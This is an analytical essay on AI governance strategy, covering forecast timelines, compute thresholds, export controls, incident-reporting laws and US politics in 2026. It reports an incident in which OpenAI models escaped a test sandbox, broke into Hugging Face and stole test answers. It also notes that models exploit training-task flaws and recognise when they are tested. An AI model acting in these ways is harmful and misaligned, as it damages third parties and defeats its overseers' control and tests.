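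Ord also worried about credibility. Many news outlets had treated the 2027 scenario as a firm prediction, so he expected some people to dismiss its authors, and perhaps everyone with similar concerns, once that year passed without incident. The scenario had included a note since November 2025 explaining what its authors meant by 2027.

The test depends on the probability of arrival before a project finishes, which a median alone doesn't show. Two forecasters could both give 2032 as their median, while one gives a 10 per cent chance of arrival by the start of 2029 and the other gives 35 per cent. The state-law campaign would keep 90 per cent of its value on the first forecast and 65 per cent on the second. Conversely, a forecaster can move the median by several years without much changing the probability that matters to a project due to finish next spring.

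Planning only for the most likely period is no better. In Kokotajlo's distribution, the most likely presidential term begins in January 2029 and has a 35 per cent chance, so a strategist who prepared only for that term would be unprepared in 65 per cent of cases. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs AI to arrive after 2027, or if it needs the crucial events to happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

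### Laws with starting dates

Laws are convenient for this test because their starting dates are public. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

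The table shows the chance that each duty starts before AI arrives. Ord's column uses his estimate of a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within three years, and the other two use the top-expert milestone. The November column assumes no deliberate slowdown.

| Duty | Ord, March 2026 | Kokotajlo, as Ord gave it in March 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, January 2027 | Over 90% | Over 90% | Nearly 100% |
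| First EU duties, December 2027 | Over 90% | 72–90% | About 35–65% |
| Illinois audits, 2028 | Over 90% | 72–90% | 35–65% or less |
| Second EU duties, August 2028 | Over 90% | 72–90% | Below the December 2027 figure |

Someone with Ord's views has little reason to worry about any of these dates. On the November forecast, the RAISE Act is in time and each of the others has roughly an even chance of being in time. The first EU duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, which was certainly early enough. On the same forecast, postponing them by 16 months has put between a third and two thirds of their value at risk.

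These are also the most favourable figures, because a duty only begins to work on its starting date. After that, an Illinois auditor still has to examine the company and write a report, and somebody has to act on it. Officials could learn something useful within days of the RAISE Act taking effect, because it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The state-law campaigners could shorten the lead time for part of their law in the same way, by requiring incident reports from the day it takes effect and the full safety plans later.

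Old forecasts need a correction for the time that has passed. Ord read Kokotajlo's distribution as giving a 10 per cent chance of arrival within a year, by about March 2027. If that date passes without arrival and nothing else has changed, the chance of arrival after January 2029 rises from 72 per cent to 80 per cent (0.72 ÷ 0.90). In practice, other evidence has usually changed too, and this year the new evidence has favoured earlier arrival.

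### Two attempts to sort strategies by timeline

Some writers have tried to say which kinds of strategy suit short timelines and which suit long ones, instead of testing strategies one at a time. Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2022), did this in *AGI Timelines in Governance* in December 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Campos compared a world in which it arrives in 5 to 10 years with one in which it takes 15 to 20, and put the dividing line at 2030.

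If AGI came before 2030, Campos saw an 85 per cent chance that an existing developer would build it and a 70 per cent chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect. He therefore recommended trying to influence the companies directly, recruiting senior researchers and highly motivated young people, and being wary of plans that needed many actors to coordinate. After 2030, he expected more companies and some governments to be in the race, and thought China was more likely to lead. Those conditions favoured general community building, contacts with Chinese researchers and work with national governments.

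The percentages attached to the recommendations are easy to misread. The 75 per cent beside corporate governance is Campos's confidence that such work is more promising under short timelines than under long ones. It does not measure how much more promising the work is, which someone choosing between two jobs would want to know.

Readers also objected that nobody should have "a timeline" when the uncertainty is so great. Campos replied that large funders should plan for the whole distribution of possible timelines, but that this would take more resources than individuals and small organisations have, so they should aim to have solved their part of the problem by a particular year. That is a reasonable way to organise work, but choosing the year still requires the distribution, because the risk of being late is very different for a 2028 deadline than for a 2032 one.

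Campos argued against pursuing national law because it would take too long. Advocates would first have to shift public opinion, because politicians would act only if voters cared, and a shift that large would probably take more than seven years. Four years later, some of this has held up. Congress has not passed a law that constrains how companies train frontier models, let alone one as strong as Campos had in mind, such as a requirement to isolate the most advanced models during training. President Biden issued an executive order on AI within a year of the post, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

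Public opinion may also have moved slowly. The 2027 scenario's estimate of how much the public would care about AI was the least accurate of the predictions its authors graded this August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The survey they had chosen showed no rise, but they believe that AI has become much more prominent and that the survey may have been a poor measure.

But the claim that law must wait for public opinion has held up poorly. SB 53 became law without the help of headlines, less than three years after Campos wrote, and New York and Illinois followed. These are state laws, and weaker than what Campos meant by strong policy, so they don't refute his 70 per cent. But they show that a useful first step can take about three years. Anyone who read the post in 2022 and gave up on American legislation altogether would have missed these laws.

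Events can also shorten the lead time. The Trump administration's interest in vetting models, for example, followed the previews of Mythos. A jump in capabilities can therefore bring *T* closer and shorten *L* at the same time. A planner who assumes that governments will move at their usual speed will be too pessimistic about proposals that are already drafted when the jump comes.

One of Campos's recommendations quickly became obsolete. He leaned towards not publicising AGI risk if timelines were short, because governments might hear mainly that AGI was powerful and join the race. He added that this applied only while governments knew little about the subject. Five months later, prominent scientists and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which made the risk largely public knowledge.

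A later analysis on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, adds a second variable. It sorts three broad strategies by timeline and by how hard alignment turns out to be, from problems that current techniques can solve to problems that may have no solution. The strategies are:

- Cooperative development, in which several developers build AI under regulation and use it early for defence, for example against cyberattacks.
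- Strategic advantage, in which one country or a small coalition tries to build aligned AI first.
- A global moratorium, in which states agree to halt development above some level of capability.

Cooperation comes out best when alignment is easy, or when timelines are long, however hard alignment is. A race for strategic advantage looks better when timelines are fairly short and alignment is moderately difficult. A moratorium comes out best when timelines are extremely short, or when alignment is very hard and timelines are not long. The analysis defines short as under 5 years and long as over 20.

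The analysis recommends a moratorium most strongly when there is least time to negotiate one, even though it rates a moratorium the hardest of the three strategies to enact. Its comparison assumes that all three are feasible in principle and that the reader has no prior preference among them, so a planner who uses it has to account for lead time separately. A strategy with a 30 per cent chance of being completed in time is a worse choice than one with a 70 per cent chance, even if it would be twice as good once completed.

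One suggested partial remedy is for states to agree in advance on a moratorium that starts automatically after a specified warning sign. States could then do most of the negotiating before it becomes urgent, but somebody would still have to start while timelines look longer. The test is also incomplete for any strategy meant to change *T*, such as a moratorium, which would delay arrival if it worked. For such a strategy, *L* is the time needed to bring the slowdown into force, and part of the benefit is that every other slow strategy becomes more likely to finish in time.

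Acting on a timeline that is too short can also do harm, partly by reducing the time actually available. According to the analysis, a country that pursues strategic advantage too early may speed up AI development and worsen international rivalry without securing the lead it wanted.

### When institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dispute the assumption behind all these calculations, that the arrival of a capable system is the event that matters. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but argue that the pace of social transformation depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. A hospital or a court has to change its procedures, contracts and staff before it can make much use of a better model. The paper contrasts this position with what it calls technological determinism,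 the belief that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles aside.

The argument extends the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which two of them wrote in April 2025. The essay counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Recent experience gives the argument some support. Todd found that forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress on tests, but that most had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

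If they are right, many strategies have more time than the capability forecasts suggest. A strategy aimed at a capability's effects on society has to finish before *T* + *D*, where *D* is the lag between the capability and those effects, so the share of value kept becomes P(*T* + *D* > *L*). On the distribution that Ord divided by presidential term, work finished in January 2033 keeps 37 per cent of its value. With a four-year lag, the same work is in time if the capability arrives after January 2029, so it keeps 72 per cent. An assumption about institutions can therefore matter as much as a large disagreement about AI progress.

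The lag does not apply to every harm. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, no hospital or government had to adopt anything first, and no AI yet outperformed top experts at virtually all tasks. For harms like that, *D* is zero, and a strategy that treats the arrival of transformative AI as its deadline would be too late. AI research inside the leading companies may also escape most of the usual delays, because the people who build the systems can use them before outsiders can. The Indian Express quotes METR as having seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks there. Kapoor and colleagues do not rule this out, and they list the prospects for AI that improves itself among the topics on which society needs more evidence.

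Slow institutions also lengthen *L* when a strategy depends on legislatures, regulators or courts. A planner who adds four years to the deadline because organisations adapt slowly should ask whether the strategy relies on organisations that adapt just as slowly. The extra time is most useful for strategies that can be carried out faster than the institutions they are meant to protect can adapt.

The deadline used to test a strategy therefore has to match the harm the strategy addresses. The EU's high-risk duties mainly cover uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit, where adoption takes time, so they are probably more likely to be in time than the table suggests. The RAISE Act and the Illinois audits address catastrophic dangers that may appear inside a company before it has sold anything, so they should be tested against the capability forecasts, and even those dates may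 be too late. The state-law campaigners want officials to learn of the same kind of danger, so they should not count on slow adoption to give them more time.

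## When the technology no longer fits the rule

The campaigners' third assumption was that their law would cover the models and activities that cause harm. Companies need to know in advance whether a law applies to them, and officials need something they can check, so a statute can't simply refer to "dangerous models". Legislators instead choose a measurable proxy, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, the country where a chip is located, or the date a company puts a model on sale.

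A proxy is useful as long as it rises and falls with what it stands for. In comments on a draft California policy report, LawAI, a legal research organisation, said lawmakers should expect that, by default, the two will stop moving together, perhaps soon. A law may then burden large systems that have turned out to be manageable, miss small ones that have become dangerous, or do both.

### Compute thresholds

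A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a law imposes extra duties on an AI model's developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a company would need about 3,200 of them running for three months to reach the EU threshold and about 32,000 to reach the state thresholds.

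When legislators chose these thresholds, training compute was a reasonable guide to capability. Developers had improved their models mostly by making them bigger and training them on more text, and a model's error in predicting text fell fairly predictably as compute increased. Companies could also estimate a model's training compute in advance, and the expense of compute kept university projects and small start-ups well below the thresholds.

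Better methods have weakened the connection between training compute and capability. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines benchmark results with estimates of training compute to work out how much of the improvement in AI comes from more computation and how much from better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years).

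The other change is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and receives a reward for succeeding. It can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, which measures how badly the underlying model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on a common limit based on that loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gave Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

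| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also warned that such a limit might push developers towards even more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to exploit flaws in its training tasks to get a higher score.

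IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. In a post covered by the article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a legal threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss some highly capable models.

This depends on whether Anthropic counts operations the way the law does. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If Anthropic had reported only the original run, a model at 9 × 10^25 might have crossed the threshold after another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes this later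 training. The two counts therefore seem to match closely enough. The European count is somewhat wider, because the Act's recitals add the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

However, Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the threshold still covers the models that matter most today but misses others that are nearly as good.

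SB 53 places its duties on companies, but most of those duties concern only a company's models above the compute threshold. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model above the threshold, and a "large" one if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. A company whose models all stay below the threshold has no duties under the act. Suppose a large frontier developer trains its flagship with 2 × 10^26 operations and a coding model with 6 × 10^25. It must publish a safety framework for the flagship, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the coding model or report an incident that the coding model causes. The definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a copy of the act's text, also refers to what a developer does with "a frontier model".

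Legislators foresaw some of this, and gave their laws ways to update the line:

- The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms or hardware. It can also designate a particular model below the line as a systemic risk, and a company above the line can argue that its model does not pose one.
- California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The aim, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill, is to keep its scope in step with advances in technology.
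- The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency replace the threshold by regulation, as the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows.

California's arrangement is the slowest of these. If the department recommends a lower number this January, the legislature might pass it by the autumn and it might take effect in January 2028. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the department gave its advice would take about 1.7 × 10^25 by then.

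Lowering the threshold is still worth doing. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. The revenue test would exempt most small companies from the heavier duties. But a tenfold cut gains only about 15 months on the estimate above, so legislators who make it should also let an agency change the number later. They could instead cover every model that a large developer trains above some modest level of capability. Coverage would then correspond more closely to the danger, but it would depend on tests that can detect dangerous capabilities, and Kaplan notes that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

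So the threshold is getting worse at identifying dangerous models, but the strategy behind SB 53 can survive a change of threshold. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes the act as a way to generate evidence for later policy, at a time when legislators could do harm by acting too early or by waiting. An imperfect threshold is acceptable for that purpose if the evidence it produces leads someone to correct it.

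### Chip export controls

The American government uses export controls to stop companies from selling the best AI chips to China. This strategy depends on two assumptions, that Chinese developers will then have less computing power and that they will build weaker models as a result.

DeepSeek appeared to break the second link in January 2025, when it matched OpenAI's o1 approach at much lower cost. Lintz, among others, thought this somewhat weakened the case for controls. Dario Amodei argued the opposite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. He thought DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older for much less money, but that this was not unusual, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year. On that trend alone, a developer seven to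 ten months behind should pay between a third and a half as much.

Amodei also pointed out that companies were spending more on training despite the savings, because each chip now yielded more capability. He expected AI more capable than most humans to require millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he estimated was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. As the head of a competing company, he had an interest in this conclusion, but his reasoning is sound, though limited.

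Whether DeepSeek weakened the chip export controls depends on what they are for. If they are meant to stop China from ever building a dangerous model, such as one that can help make a biological weapon, greater efficiency weakens them, because a small stock of chips will eventually be enough. If they are meant to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, greater efficiency matters less, because both sides benefit from it and the side with more chips can still do more.

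The first link was more plainly flawed, because the controls tracked where a chip was, but a developer can use chips in another country. Chinese companies got computing power without importing Nvidia chips by renting them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

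Early evidence suggests that this access was valuable. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate because it wants the rule removed, but it would have little reason to object to the rule if chips had stopped mattering after DeepSeek.

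Estimates of China's lag have changed little in nearly two years. In January 2025 Lintz estimated it at three to twelve months. Amodei now estimates six months to a year, according to the business site Inc. Russia. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a larger gap for open-weight models in general.

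These numbers measure slightly different things. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that American companies keep to themselves, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer than three months. None of the estimates shows what the lag would have been without export controls, so a steady lag might mean the controls had no effect, or that they held back developers who would otherwise have caught up.

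On balance, the controls had a gap that the government could close, and it has now tried to. But the fix came late and doesn't restore the two-year lead that some people once hoped to use for safety work. The next year or so should show whether the fix works. If Moonshot keeps releasing major models about every six months without the overseas chips, the controls matter less than their supporters think. It would also be a bad sign if Chinese developers kept pace mainly by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), because no rule about who may use a chip would stop that.

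### Rules triggered by release

Many AI rules apply when a company releases a model to the public. A release is easy to see, and applying rules then made sense when companies sold their best systems soon after finishing them. This timing is based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous when outsiders can use it.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Kaplan's charts then confirmed the gap at Anthropic. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), they show three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the last scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

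Some of these models may never be released. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (posting as thezvi, 2026) describes a model from Anthropic's August risk report that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use. A rule that takes effect only on release would never apply to it. Outsiders who see only released models also misjudge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. The acceleration that METR found is much clearer when internal models are included.

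The Hugging Face break-in showed that such models can do harm before release. OpenAI was testing how well its systems could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block them. The systems used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. KQED reported that one of the two models involved was more capable than anything OpenAI had released.

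Existing laws cover internal use only in part. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and its definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. SB 53 goes further. It ties transparency reports to a model's release, but it requires the summaries of internal-use risk described in LegiScan's *Bill Text* whether or not the model is released.

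But those summaries are periodic, and officials also need to hear about a break-in when it happens. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the Hugging Face incident against the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death, and so didn't apply. The fourth has several conditions, and all of them must be met:

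- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models did get around controls, but they may simply have tried everything that might solve the task.
- This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The test was meant to elicit hacking, though probably not an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
- The incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

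They conclude that the laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report. They also criticise the laws' design, because officials often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until they have the information a report is supposed to provide.

McCandlish gives a different explanation, that the 10^26 threshold left the incident outside the law. The two explanations are compatible, but they call for different changes to the law. A better definition of "incident" would not have covered the models if they used fewer than 10^26 operations, and lowering the threshold would have made no difference if they used more. Legislators who want to be sure the law covers the next such incident should change both the definition and the threshold.

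In September, Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI reporting rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, and the usual reporting deadline would fall from 15 days to two. They would also report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research.

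Some of the companies want changes too. OpenAI has asked California to extend its AI law to conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That wording would cover the Hugging Face incident without requiring anyone to decide whether a model was being deceptive. Amodei would require risk assessments before each training run and before internal use, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

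Such reporting duties can backfire if legislators draft them badly. A company that must report only what its risk assessments find has a reason to do fewer assessments or make them less thorough, so Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards for assessments. They also prefer regular reports to reports tied to a launch, because a launch date gives everyone a reason to hurry.

Checks before release are still a sensible response to other harms. A model that helps strangers write malicious software, for example, becomes more dangerous when millions of people can use it. But release is too late a trigger for harm that starts inside the company, so legislators need to add an earlier one. They may not be able to do so in time. Wiblin points out that a law California passes next year would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect on signing, but it needs a two-thirds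 vote in both houses.

### A broken measure or a broken strategy

The following test separates the two:

1. State what the rule is supposed to control, without mentioning the measure.
2. Imagine that officials could observe that thing directly and without error. If the strategy would then work, the measure is at fault. If it would still fail, the strategy is.
3. If the measure is at fault, find a replacement that officials can really observe. Estimate how long it would take to put into law, and how long it would stay accurate.

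SB 53 passes the second step because, if California officials knew exactly which models were dangerous, they could apply the act's duties to those models and learn much of what they want to know, regardless of how much compute the training used.

An international agreement to control AI by monitoring large data centres is more vulnerable. backslashN took Anthropic's figures as bad news for most such proposals. One of them, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods, on the grounds that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Even if the inspectors counted every operation in those clusters perfectly, the agreement would fail if somebody could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to monitor. It therefore depends on dangerous AI remaining expensive to train.

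That assumption has not clearly failed yet. The strongest models may still use more than 10^26 operations. McCandlish himself describes computing power as an important foundation of AI research, much of which consists of experiments outside the final training run. But only about 3,200 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in three months, and inspectors would find it much harder to account for every cluster that size. People who favour such an agreement should estimate when developers will be able to train a dangerous model on a cluster that inspectors can't detect, and whether they can negotiate the agreement before then.

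The third step can also change the verdict on a strategy whose only fault is its measure. If California's better reporting rules start in January 2028, then under the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues they have roughly an even chance of being too late, even though the idea behind them is sound. The state-law campaigners can avoid some of this delay by writing their bill from the start to cover a large developer's internal models as well as its products, require reports on a fixed schedule, and let an agency change the numbers without a new vote.

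## Which strategies depend on who holds power

Even with a well-drafted bill, campaigners need officials who will pass it, and American voters replaced many of those officials on 3 November 2026. The next morning, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely. Hashim, who writes for the newsletter Transformer, expected Congress to pass a law in the first few months of 2027 that would set tough safety standards and require testing and approval of the most powerful models.

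Lintz downgraded national legislation modelled on SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, and in the same post estimated that the Democrats had a 70 per cent chance of winning the House in 2026 and a 20 per cent chance of winning the Senate. They won both, and the case for a national law has improved mainly because different people will vote on it.

### Four questions about political dependence

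Campaigners can find out how far a strategy depends on who is in office by asking:

1. Which officials must agree, and how many of them?
2. What would make them agree?
3. If they refuse, could another jurisdiction do the job?
4. When is the next chance that the officials, or their minds, will change?

The law that Hashim expects needs a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature. It needs 60 senators because a smaller majority can't end a filibuster, which a minority can use to block most bills. Democrats will have 56 senators, so they need four Republicans. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress can override a veto with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. That would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

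Four Republican senators may not be hard to find. Wiblin names three who have pushed for action on AI (Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn) and cites polling in which almost 80 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. Finding eleven would be much harder, and Wiblin suspects that a bill weak enough to attract them would not be worth much.

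That leaves President Trump. When a reporter asked him in September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he replied "No, I don't have any", according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. A few days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill anyway, because he hates losing, may replace the advisers he blames for the defeat, and will face less resistance from AI companies that are preparing for a Democratic president. These are guesses about one man, so they leave less room for error than a forecast that four Republican senators will agree, which can be right even if the forecaster is wrong about several of them.

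This matters for where campaigners put their effort, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a bill has a 70 per cent chance of passing Congress and a 25 per cent chance that Trump would then sign it. Its overall chance of being signed into law is about 18 per cent. Raising the chance of passage to 90 per cent would increase this to only about 23 per cent, while raising the chance of a signature to 50 per cent would increase it to 35 per cent.

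The new Congress meets in January 2027, but the next scheduled change of president is in January 2029. A strategy that has to wait for a different president therefore has at least a 28 per cent chance of being too late under the distribution Ord took from Kokotajlo, and a higher chance under the November forecasts.

### Policy windows

Officials also change their minds between elections, and the best-known account of when they do so comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that three things develop largely independently of one another:

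- Problems: officials come to see some condition as needing action, often after a crisis or a change in a statistic they watch.
- Policies: specialists draft and revise proposals, sometimes for years before anybody in power wants them.
- Politics: elections, the national mood and organised interests change what politicians are willing to do.

A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives supporters the chance to connect a problem, a proposal and favorable politics. Elections and budget deadlines open windows on known dates, while disasters open them without notice. Most windows soon close because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, attention moves on, or the people in office change. Supporters rarely have time to write a good proposal while a window is open, so those who already have one are at an advantage.

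Kingdon's account explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, because a policy window is easy to identify once a law has passed. But campaigners can still use it to ask whether a recognized problem, a workable proposal or political support is missing.

AI risk received plenty of attention in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face. On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to slow down. Dozens of members of Congress began promoting proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

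However, Republican leaders opposed emergency legislation, and the House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign. Democrats seemed ready to wait for the majority they expected to win, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Senators were working on a bipartisan bill to make companies test for catastrophic dangers, but they had not published a text. On 16 September, eight days after Coxon resigned, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the election was "essentially shut".

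Wiblin guesses that it will take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in to change Trump's mind or produce a majority that can override him, so he wants people to draft the legislation now. He expects the debate after such an incident to involve many legislators who know little about AI and a public that wants a simple remedy, probably a ban on superintelligence. A bill that only specialists can explain may then be of little use, even if it is ready.

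Campaigners can also use a window too early. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argues that advocates used too much of the window that ChatGPT opened in late 2022 to push for rules on systems that did not yet exist. Such rules impose immediate costs on companies, while their benefits are distant and hard to see. Advocates usually hedge their warnings, but politicians in short meetings remember the frightening scenario, and the advocates lose credibility if it doesn't happen when expected. Pressing for binding rules early also gave their opponents a reason to organise.

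Leicht would rather have used the window to build institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which had gained expertise without making many enemies. The American record since then supports him. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, but the American institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Wiblin regards it as the likely home of federal AI regulation. Leicht conceded that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, because there may be no later window.

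### Why politicians did not act

Leicht went further in March 2025. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, argued that the approach that had worked in 2023 was finished. At that time independent experts briefed senior politicians who knew little about AI, and added advice about its risks. His main example was Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, who met safety advocates repeatedly, founded the first AI safety institute and hosted an international summit. Leicht thought this could not be repeated in the countries that matter most for AI, for four reasons:

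- Advocates could no longer make the first impression. In 2023 politicians knew that they were ignorant and welcomed an explanation. By 2025 they knew more, and believed they knew more still, so they no longer needed the information that had made the advice welcome.
- Experts no longer seemed neutral. An aide could discover in one search which side a visitor had taken over SB 1047, and Republicans already associated safety rules with Biden.
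- Voters supported safety rules when pollsters asked, but they did not rank them among their priorities, so a politician gained little by acting.
- No party had adopted the cause. Republicans saw it as Democratic enough to attack, while Democrats did not care about it enough to enact it when they won.

Congress passes some bills with support from both parties when they attract little attention. Leicht doubted that safety policy could pass this way, because it was costly enough that one party would gain by turning it into a public fight.

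He warned against renaming "AI safety" as "AI security" while keeping all the old demands, because he thought politicians would see through it. He also warned against what he called poisoned wins, including broad state laws and alliances with opponents of data centres. If a clause in a state's AI law drove start-ups away, the safety movement's opponents would blame the movement and bring it up in every later debate. He doubted that state laws could achieve enough to justify that risk.

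In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour gave almost the opposite diagnosis. Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of the campaign group ControlAI, found that most lawmakers he dealt with had never heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk it poses. He thinks policy organisations had spent a decade finding respectable reasons not to tell them. A lawmaker has to notice the issue, learn about it, come to care and then act. Alfour considers caring the easiest step, because people want to stay alive.

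His evidence came from Britain, where ControlAI briefed over 150 lawmakers in little more than a year. Of these, 112 backed a statement that named the risk of extinction and called for binding regulation. The House of Lords debated the subject twice in January 2026.

One reader counted only about 35 signatories from the 650-member House of Commons. A motion about the dangers of chatbots had attracted 33 that same winter, so the signatures might reflect a general dislike of AI. Another reader pointed out that signing a statement requires no sacrifice, whereas voting for a law that is costly for companies requires conviction. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are also probably more sympathetic than those who refuse. Alfour replied that he was claiming only that experts had been wrong to tell him politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. His figures support that claim, but they don't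 show that briefings lead to laws.

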